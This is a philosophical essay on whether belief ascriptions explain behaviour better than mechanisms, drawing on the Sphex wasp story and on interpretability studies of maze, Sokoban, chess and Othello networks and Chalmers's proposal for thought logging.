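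Yablo recognises a version of this problem and calls it the threat from within. It comes from Putnam's story about a planet exactly like ours, except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, which philosophers call "twater". Yablo wants water and his double on that planet wants twater, but both reach out a hand in the same way. The object of the desire therefore seems to be an unnecessary detail, like the scarlet of the target. A more proportional cause would be some inner state that the two of them share, which could be described without mentioning water or anything else outside their heads.

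Yablo answers that proportionality rules out a cause only if a part of that cause would have been enough by itself to produce the effect. A desire for water can take many inner forms, and if we ascribe the desire without specifying its form, it contains no inner state that could have produced the effect alone.

Yablo also has examples in which an explanation needs to mention the outside world. In one, from the philosopher W. V. Quine, a cat jumps onto a roof because it wants to get onto that roof. The brain states that would count as wanting this share no manageable anatomical description, and Quine thought that wants and fears provide "seemingly indispensable ways of grouping events". His reasoning is close to Bennett's and has the same weakness, because someone may yet find a group of cells that is active in every case.

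The belief explanation in Yablo's other example is harder to replace with a description of inner states. A contestant wins a quiz because most of their beliefs about snack food are true. For example, they correctly believe that salty snacks make people thirsty. The contestant would still have won if the questions had been different, or if the facts had been different and their beliefs had changed to match. The particular beliefs and the state of the contestant's brain are therefore too specific to be the cause, which is that the beliefs matched the facts.

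This gives the truth of beliefs an explanatory role, much as success semantics does. But a thermostat also keeps a room comfortable because the curl of its strip matches the temperature. Matching explains success in both cases, but only the contestant is clearly a believer. So Yablo's argument defends belief explanations against replacement by neural ones, but it doesn't show which systems have beliefs. Determining that still requires comparing the belief explanation with the best alternative at a similar level of detail.

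### Short and long mechanisms

The comparison depends especially on how long the mechanism takes to describe, because everything that behaves has a mechanism but only some mechanisms are short. Bennett quotes a 1988 remark in which Dennett, who rejected the redundancy argument, accepted that finding a "much too simple" mechanism is real evidence against explaining a system by its beliefs.

The rule about 66 and 70 degrees makes the thermostat's beliefs unnecessary, but a complete list of Maria's nerve signals doesn't make hers unnecessary. These conclusions are consistent because a belief can summarise what the many parts of a long and varied mechanism achieve. A description of a short mechanism is already a summary, so ascribing a belief only says the same thing less accurately. Length alone doesn't justify ascribing beliefs, though. A complete description of a thunderstorm would be enormous,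 but explaining the storm doesn't require attributing beliefs or desires to it.

People can easily mistake a striking failure for the discovery of a short mechanism. The standard example is the digger wasp *Sphex*. The wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to the entrance of her burrow and leaves it there while she goes in, apparently to check the burrow. She then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is in the burrow, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. In the popular version of the story, an experimenter did this forty times and the wasp never learned. Dennett used the story from 1973 onwards, and the writer Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mindless behaviour that looks intelligent.

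Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced it back to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who described the experiment in 1879. Fabre did move one wasp's cricket forty times. But he also visited another colony of the same species, where the wasps gave up the extra checks after a few attempts and dragged their crickets straight in. He dismissed these wasps as a clever minority. Later experimenters got mixed results too:

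| Experimenter | Wasps | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | Several colonies | Some wasps never stopped checking, others stopped after a few trials |
| George and Elizabeth Peckham, around 1900 | One American *Sphex* | Stopped after four checks on two days and seven on another |
| Gerard Baerends, 1941 | A species that hunts caterpillars | Up to twenty checks before stopping |
| Walter Teschner, 1959 | A related species | No more than three or four checks |
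| Jane Brockmann, 1985 | 31 *Sphex* | Twelve checked all fifteen times, ten stopped sooner, nine did not finish |

The engineer Dean Wooldridge popularized the story in 1963 but left out Fabre's name and the contrary evidence. Keijzer thinks Wooldridge probably took it from a 1931 book by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, which reports the Peckhams' result immediately after Fabre's.

The checks may also be more sensible than they look. Some wasps turn around inside the burrow to pull their prey in, and Brockmann thought that repeated checking kept the prey from getting stuck. One of Teschner's wasps had a burrow on a steep slope, and her caterpillar kept sliding away by itself. On the seventh attempt, she held it above the entrance, braced it with her legs while she turned, and got it in.

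Even if every *Sphex* had checked her burrow forty times, this would have revealed a short mechanism for only a small part of wasp behavior. The wasps that Baerends studied look after several nests at once. By adding and removing caterpillars in artificial nests, he and his wife showed that a wasp assesses a nest's supply on a single visit and adjusts how much food she brings, sometimes into the next day. A rule about checking the burrow explains none of this. The forty checks therefore do little to settle whether wasps have beliefs, which is still an open question.

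Keijzer suggests that the story is persuasive partly because the experimenter seems to have complete control over the wasp. In one study, people stopped seeing moving shapes as alive when they could start the display themselves. If Keijzer is right, the feeling "Oh, so that's all it was!" may be a reaction to control rather than a reliable sign that someone has found a short mechanism. Bennett's verdict on the chameleon can still be correct, because his example stipulates a simple mechanism. But in real cases someone has to show that the mechanism is simple and that it explains as much behaviour as the beliefs were supposed to explain.

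### When the pattern has to continue

The best reason for ascribing beliefs to a system with a complex mechanism is that doing so may help predict what it will do in new situations. But a description that fits all past behaviour may still fail in a new case. Someone who had watched the wasp *Sphex* only in nature might have said that she wants the cricket in her burrow and goes in first to make sure that nothing is in the way. This explanation fits her normal behaviour, and it suggests that if someone keeps moving the cricket while she is inside, she will pull it straight in after one or two checks. That prediction would have been right about one of the colonies Fabre studied and wrong about another.

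Kim raised a general version of this problem with the example of jade, which is the name of two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If every sample a geologist has tested was jadeite, the results give no reason to expect the same of nephrite. Likewise, if the states that count as one belief are as physically varied as Fodor thought, it is hard to see why what was true of past cases should be true of new ones. Fodor could only reply that special sciences evidently do find reliable laws. *Why is there anything except physics?* (Loewer 2009) takes its title and its subject from a question Fodor asked in this dispute.

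Bennett answered that natural selection or learning can explain why an animal's many mechanisms serve one goal, and so give us reason to expect its behavior to serve that goal in new situations too. This expectation is strongest when the new situation resembles those in which the animal evolved or learned. Fabre thought that instincts fit natural conditions perfectly and can't cope with artificial ones. He overstated both points, but he was right that success in natural conditions gives only limited grounds for expecting success in artificial ones.

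The problem also arises with more complex animals. Imagine a rescue dog that finds people lost in the mountains. It swims, climbs and digs through snow to reach them, and no simple rule covers everything it does. The dog may want to find people, as its handler says, or it may want to find dog treats, since the volunteers who played lost hikers in training all carried them. If the handler starts out thinking these explanations equally likely, a thousand successful training searches wouldn't change the odds, because both explanations predicted every success. The difference matters on the first real rescue, when the hiker has no treats.

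The handler could test whether the smell of treats guides the dog by running a search without them. If that were impossible, some knowledge of the mechanism would help. Suppose a vet finds that an old infection has left the dog unable to smell the treats. The dog has still been finding people, so the smell of treats can't have been guiding it. *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation* (2026) makes the related point that what we should conclude from a language model's performance depends partly on how likely we thought each possible strategy was beforehand.

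In this case, the mechanism supports the belief explanation instead of making it redundant. The vet doesn't need a complete account of the dog's brain, which would be hard to use on a mountain anyway because nobody could list every scent and gust of wind the dog will meet. One fact about the dog's nose gives the handler better reason to expect the dog to look for the hiker, although neither the handler nor the vet can predict which way it will go.

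## What has been found inside trained neural policies

Researchers can examine all of a neural policy, whereas the vet could examine only part of the dog. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this to a physicist being able to see and move every atom. Researchers can record every weight (the numbers fixed by training) and every activation (the numbers the network computes from a particular input). They can rerun an input and get exactly the same result, or change any number partway through the calculation and see what happens.

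Even so, Ayonrinde and Jaburi say understanding networks "remains elusive". A training program adjusted the weights repeatedly until the network did well, and nobody designed or labeled them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think an explanation has to be shorter than the data it covers, but they add that a zip file is also shorter and may not help anyone understand the data.

Researchers also don't agree on what a finished explanation would look like. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work inside, has no agreed formal definition of a "mechanistic description". In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) doubt that there is one correct way to divide a network into parts, and would judge a division by how well it helps people explain, predict and control the network.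 Defenders of the redundancy argument can point to the full list of weights, which is a complete description. But when people say that a circuit has replaced talk of beliefs, they usually mean a much shorter description whose parts somebody had to choose.

### Probing and intervention

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a game-playing network registers that a door is open. The researcher records the network's activations in thousands of positions, notes whether the door was open in each, and trains a simple classifier to predict the door's state from the activations. The classifier is usually a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a number and adds up the results. If the probe also predicts the door's state in new positions, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form.

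The network may not use the information that a probe finds in it. The warmth of a laptop's case carries information about how hard the processor is working, but the processor doesn't use that information. So researchers also intervene by keeping the input the same and changing the activations to the pattern that the probe associates with a closed door. If the network then goes to look for a key, the information was affecting its behaviour.

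Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, connects these methods with two kinds of theory about what a state represents. In the first, content depends on the information the state carries, which a probe measures, and in the second, it depends on how the system uses the state, which researchers test by intervening. Success semantics is a theory of the second kind. Meeting Ramsey's job description challenge also requires showing how the system uses the state, which a probe alone cannot do.

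### The maze and the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network whose behavior is ambiguous in the same way as the rescue dog's. Lauro Langosco's team had trained the network on mazes with cheese somewhere in the top right-hand corner, so during training, going to the cheese was nearly the same as going to the corner. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

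Mini and colleagues used three distances to predict which route the network would take in about 5,000 mazes where the two routes diverge. Their predictions were 82.4% accurate, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the route to the cheese. One of the three, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, helped predict the choice even after they controlled for the number of steps. This is unexpected if the network wants the cheese and knows the maze, because cheese just behind a wall may be many steps away.

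About halfway through the network, 128 channels each contain a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. In eleven of these channels, the activations are high where the cheese is. Mini and colleagues set just one of the 32,768 activations, in one of these eleven channels, to a large positive value. The network often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

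They also replaced all eleven channels with values from another maze. This changed the network's preferred move at the fork in 40% of cases if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze. The move still changed in 11% of cases if the cheese was in the same place, so the channels also carry a little information about other things. Moving the actual cheese redirected the network more reliably than any of the edits, so other parts of the network must track it too. The edits worked less well for places far from the route to the top right-hand corner.

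The obvious way to describe an edited network is to say that it thinks the cheese is over there. If we also assume that it wants cheese, this belief predicts that it will make whatever moves lead to that spot, such as left in one maze and up in another. These predictions are often right, even though Mini and colleagues did not trace how the later layers turn a high activation into a series of moves. The belief is therefore a useful summary of a mechanism that nobody has fully described. The summary is rough, because it doesn't predict that the network will be harder to steer towards some places than others.

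But "it wants to get over there" predicts the same moves as attributing a separate belief and desire. Mini and colleagues call the channels representations of a goal, but the channels also track the cheese, which makes them sound more like a belief. The channels would meet Papineau's criterion for belief if the network sometimes had a reason to avoid cheese and the same channels then guided it away. Nobody has reported this. Until someone does, dividing the network's state into a belief and a desire explains nothing further, though the prediction about where the network will go is still useful.

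### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a network to play Sokoban by trial and error, without building in any component for predicting what a move would do. The network still behaved as if it planned, and it solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move.

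Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a network of this type. To count as planning, the network had to form sequences of possible future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence. For each square of the board, they trained probes to predict the direction in which the network would next push a box off it, if it ever would. Other probes predicted how the network itself would next step onto the square. Probes given just 32 activations per square did this far better than similar probes given only the board.

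The predictions, drawn on the board as arrows, usually formed routes from boxes to targets. The arrows became more accurate while Bush and colleagues made the network stand still for five steps. In some levels, the network appeared to try an obvious route, find it blocked and switch to a longer one.

They then built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" along the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer they edited, the network then walked the long way in 90% to 99% of cases and pushed a box the long way in 56% to 81%. Random patterns of similar size succeeded in at most about a third of cases.

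Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how such a network builds its plans. They found that 59 of its 96 channels hold paths. If a channel for "right" has a high activation at some square, a box on that square will get pushed right. The network constructs a path as follows:

1. It activates a few squares next to the boxes and the targets.
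2. Small grids of weights extend these marks square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along the path and erase it, so that another route can take over.
4. Where two directions compete on the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

Repeatedly wiping what the path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the network's success rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Taufeeque and colleagues also used what they had learned to get the network to solve a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. They did this by multiplying the weights that extend paths by 1.4.

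This mechanistic account is full of words like "plan" and "path", but someone could instead say that activation spreads out from boxes and targets, obstacles cancel it, and the strongest direction determines the move. That rule is short, but it isn't the kind of single mechanistic generalisation that would take precedence on Bennett's view, because it describes inner states, like the rule about the enzyme in the bacterium. A rule linking the network's inputs directly to its actions would be long, because the right push can depend on a wall at the other end of the board.

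A belief sentence such as "it expects to get this box onto that target by pushing it down and then right" can be true of networks whose channels are arranged quite differently. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channels and weights in four other separately trained networks, and Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a network with another architecture. A description of one network's channels doesn't predict these findings.

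The circuit description explains the network's mistakes better than the belief description does. The path channels don't record how long a route is. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route's two halves meet first, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this fact to make it take the longer of two routes. Since every step carried a small penalty in training, one might say that the network wants to finish quickly and picks the route it thinks is shorter, but that predicts the opposite result. The belief explanation therefore summarises the mechanism well if it is about where the boxes will go, but as an account of why the network prefers short routes, it competes with the mechanistic explanation and is false. Even this account of the mechanism is partial, since 21 of the channels have no label.

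### Finding the right move and playing another

A network can also compute something and then not act on it. Erik Jenner and colleagues found in 2024 that Leela, a strong chess network, represents moves it would make later in a sequence, and that these representations affect the move it chooses now. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned priors, the network's general tendencies to favour some kinds of move, can override this look-ahead. Someone who had examined only the look-ahead might then say that the network "sees that the sacrifice wins" and wrongly expect it to play the sacrifice, while someone who had watched only the game might wrongly say that it saw nothing.

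The difference matters more for robots. In an example from *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a robot's gripper closes short of a bowl. The policy may represent the bowl in the wrong place, or it may represent the location correctly and move the arm badly. If it has the location wrong, other movements aimed at the bowl should miss in the same direction. The researchers look for internal features that could explain such failures, then hold a feature at a fixed value while the robot runs to check that it affects the policy's actions. Here, "it thinks the bowl is closer than it is" is a hypothesis about the mechanism, and an engineer would want to know whether it is true.

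### Estimating what is hidden

Statisticians and neuroscientists use "belief" more narrowly, to mean a list of probabilities, one for each possible state of the world, updated by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues asked whether networks acquire such lists without being trained to in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (2023).

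The task comes from experiments on mice. A mouse smells an odour and gets a drop of liquid 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later, except on one trial in ten, when it gets nothing. The longer the mouse waits without a drop, the more likely it is that none is coming. If no drop has come by the time half of all rewards would have arrived, the chance that one is still coming is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%. By the time 95% of rewards would have arrived, that chance has fallen to 31%.

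Hennig and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which carry information over from one moment to the next, only to predict how much reward was coming. After training, a linear readout of a network's 50 units accounted for 67% of the variation in the ideal probabilities. The networks' activity also returned to its resting state soon after the last moment at which a reward could come, as the ideal probabilities do. The activity took longer to return in a version of the task where every trial had a reward.

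Two further results make this less impressive. Networks with only two units predicted rewards about as well, but the probabilities were much harder to recover from them. A readout also accounted for 41% of the variation even in untrained networks, because a large random network responds in so many ways that some combination of its responses will resemble almost anything. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence without a comparison to untrained networks. Timing was a better guide, because every trained network took longer to settle after an odour than after a reward, as it should, and the untrained ones did not.

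If we describe a network as thinking that the reward probably isn't coming, we can predict that its expectation will fall as time passes and that a late reward will be a bigger surprise than an early one. These predictions are equally good for networks with two units and with fifty. The description is also a fair summary of what is inside the larger networks, but it adds almost nothing for the smaller ones, where we can follow two numbers directly. All of these networks only make predictions, and nothing they do affects the reward, so strictly speaking they aren't policies, and they don't have beliefs in the sense of states that combine with desires to produce actions.

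### Othello and the many narrow rules

In the board game Othello, a player captures a line of the opponent's discs by trapping it between two of their own, and the captured discs change colour. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of legal moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They reported in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) that its top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains that this is hard because whether a move is legal depends on discs all over the board, not on any simple feature of the previous move.

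Li's team found that probes could read the contents of each square from the network's activations. When they changed the activations for a square from black to white, the network predicted moves consistent with a white disc there. This kind of result would justify saying "it believes there is a white disc on e4". Attributing that belief lets us predict changes all over the board at once, since one disc can affect the legality of moves in several directions.

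Later work made the network look less like a player who understands the game. Jennifer Lin and colleagues argued in 2024 that it works out the state of the board using many narrow rules rather than a general procedure. One such rule might be that if a black disc has just landed on d3 and another is already on d5, a white disc on d4 turns black. This rule covers only one square and one direction, so the network would need many like it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses decision trees, branching lists of yes-or-no questions about the board, to find neurons that follow such rules.

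On Bennett's view, the narrow rules support attributing beliefs about the board to the network, because the attribution then has more to unify, though some people take the rules to show that the network has no real beliefs about the board. The rules also contribute to a shared state, the network's record of the board. According to the same 2025 paper, the network first updates this record and then uses it to find legal moves. The narrow rules explain how the network arrives at the record, so they are compatible with the claim that it has one.

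The two accounts lead to different expectations about unusual positions. If the network had one general procedure for capturing discs, it should do about equally well everywhere, but if it has thousands of narrow rules, it should fail where training gave it no suitable rule. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) continues this work on the same network by looking for ways to detect rule violations from its activations.

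The experiments also can't show that the belief is about discs. The network was trained only on lists of moves, and a list of moves completely determines the position, so "there is a white disc on e4" and "the moves so far are of the kind that leaves e4 white" are true in exactly the same games. The thermostat and the water tank raised the same problem. The network also doesn't want to win, since it learned from games of random legal moves; at most it wants to name a legal move.

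### Whether a capable agent must have a model

These studies each concern one network. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved something about all agents that are good enough at a wide enough range of goals. Their agent receives a goal as part of its input. A goal may have several steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then the garage", and may offer alternatives. The theorem assumes that:

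- the environment has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other;
- the agent has at least two actions, and the chance that an action in a given state leads to a given result never changes;
- the agent sees the whole state of the environment and doesn't choose at random;
- for every goal of up to n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

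Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state has a certain result. If n is greater than 1, anyone who knows what the agent would do for each goal can calculate an estimate of P whose error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For example, if P is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, the estimate is within about 7.5 percentage points of the truth, and with 10,001 steps it is within 0.75 points.

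In the proof, the agent chooses between pairs of goals. For example, a lever might open a door on some fraction of pulls, and the agent can aim for either at most 40 openings in 100 pulls or more than 40. If the door opens about half the time, a competent agent will choose the second goal. As the threshold rises from 40 one step at a time, the agent will switch to the first goal at around 50, and the point where it switches reveals the fraction.

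Richens and colleagues also proved that this method fails for agents that care only about the next step. The choices of such an agent, even a perfect one, reveal nothing about the probabilities. This fits the view that thermostats have no model of the world. The theorem also requires the agent's model to match the real environment, whereas the proofs by McGregor and colleagues allow an imaginary one.

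The word "contain" in the title is slightly too strong, though. The proof uses only the agent's choices, so it applies whatever mechanism produces them. If Block's lookup robot could pursue enough goals of this kind, it would contain a world model too. Richens and colleagues say they have shown only that the model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it for planning or knows anything. The theorem therefore supports the claim that a capable agent's behaviour depends on how the world works. Showing that the agent has a belief about the lever would still require looking inside it, or accepting Dennett's view that the pattern in its behaviour is enough.

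Researchers who edit a network's activations conclude that it has a model if it behaves sensibly afterwards. Richens and colleagues object that assuming sensible behaviour already amounts to assuming a model. But researchers can check for this behaviour instead of assuming it. The maze network could have failed to respond to the edited activation, and for some locations it did.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, has since extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't see their whole environment, and weakened the requirement on how general they must be. The theorem still doesn't apply directly to the maze and Sokoban networks, because they don't take goals as input.

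### A log of what a system thinks

Chalmers wants researchers to identify a network's beliefs and goals as well as the concepts it represents. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a system, it matters a great deal whether they form "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". It also matters whether a system that represents an earthquake believes that one has happened or has one as a goal. Chalmers calls this research propositional interpretability and proposes "thought logging" as its central challenge. A thought logger would take the facts about a network's computation, perhaps with facts about its surroundings, and list its important beliefs and goals as they change. In Chalmers's example, a chess system's log records the goal of winning, then the judgement, with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move.

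Existing methods are a long way from this. Probes find only what researchers think to look for, and training them requires examples whose correct answers are already known. Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly there. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", although a person who believed the tower was in Rome would have been able to do both.

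To avoid arguments about whether machines have minds, Chalmers would log "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat can have. We therefore couldn't use the log to determine which systems have beliefs. Its entries for a thermostat would be as unnecessary for explaining its behavior as the beliefs McCarthy attributed to thermostats.

Chalmers accepts that someone could in principle predict everything an AI system does from its algorithm, often better than from its beliefs. But he thinks that explaining its behaviour by the algorithm has three weaknesses: people may be unable to follow the explanation, it doesn't tell them why the system acted, and it may miss generalisations. The first weakness comes from human limits, so it would not apply to Nozick's Martians. The second depends on what "why" means. Taufeeque and colleagues do explain what causes their network to take the shorter route.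 If Chalmers means the system's reasons, only something that already has beliefs and goals can have those. The third is Bennett's argument, and the Sokoban networks illustrate it well, because networks with different weights have the same kinds of plans.

Chalmers is right to suggest adding "mechanism logging", a note of what inside the system is responsible for each attitude, and those networks illustrate why. A log of the Sokoban network could correctly include an expectation that it will push a box to the right. If the log also listed a goal of taking the shortest route, that entry would fit the network's behavior on nearly every level it had played, and a reader could discover that it was wrong only from the note about the mechanism.
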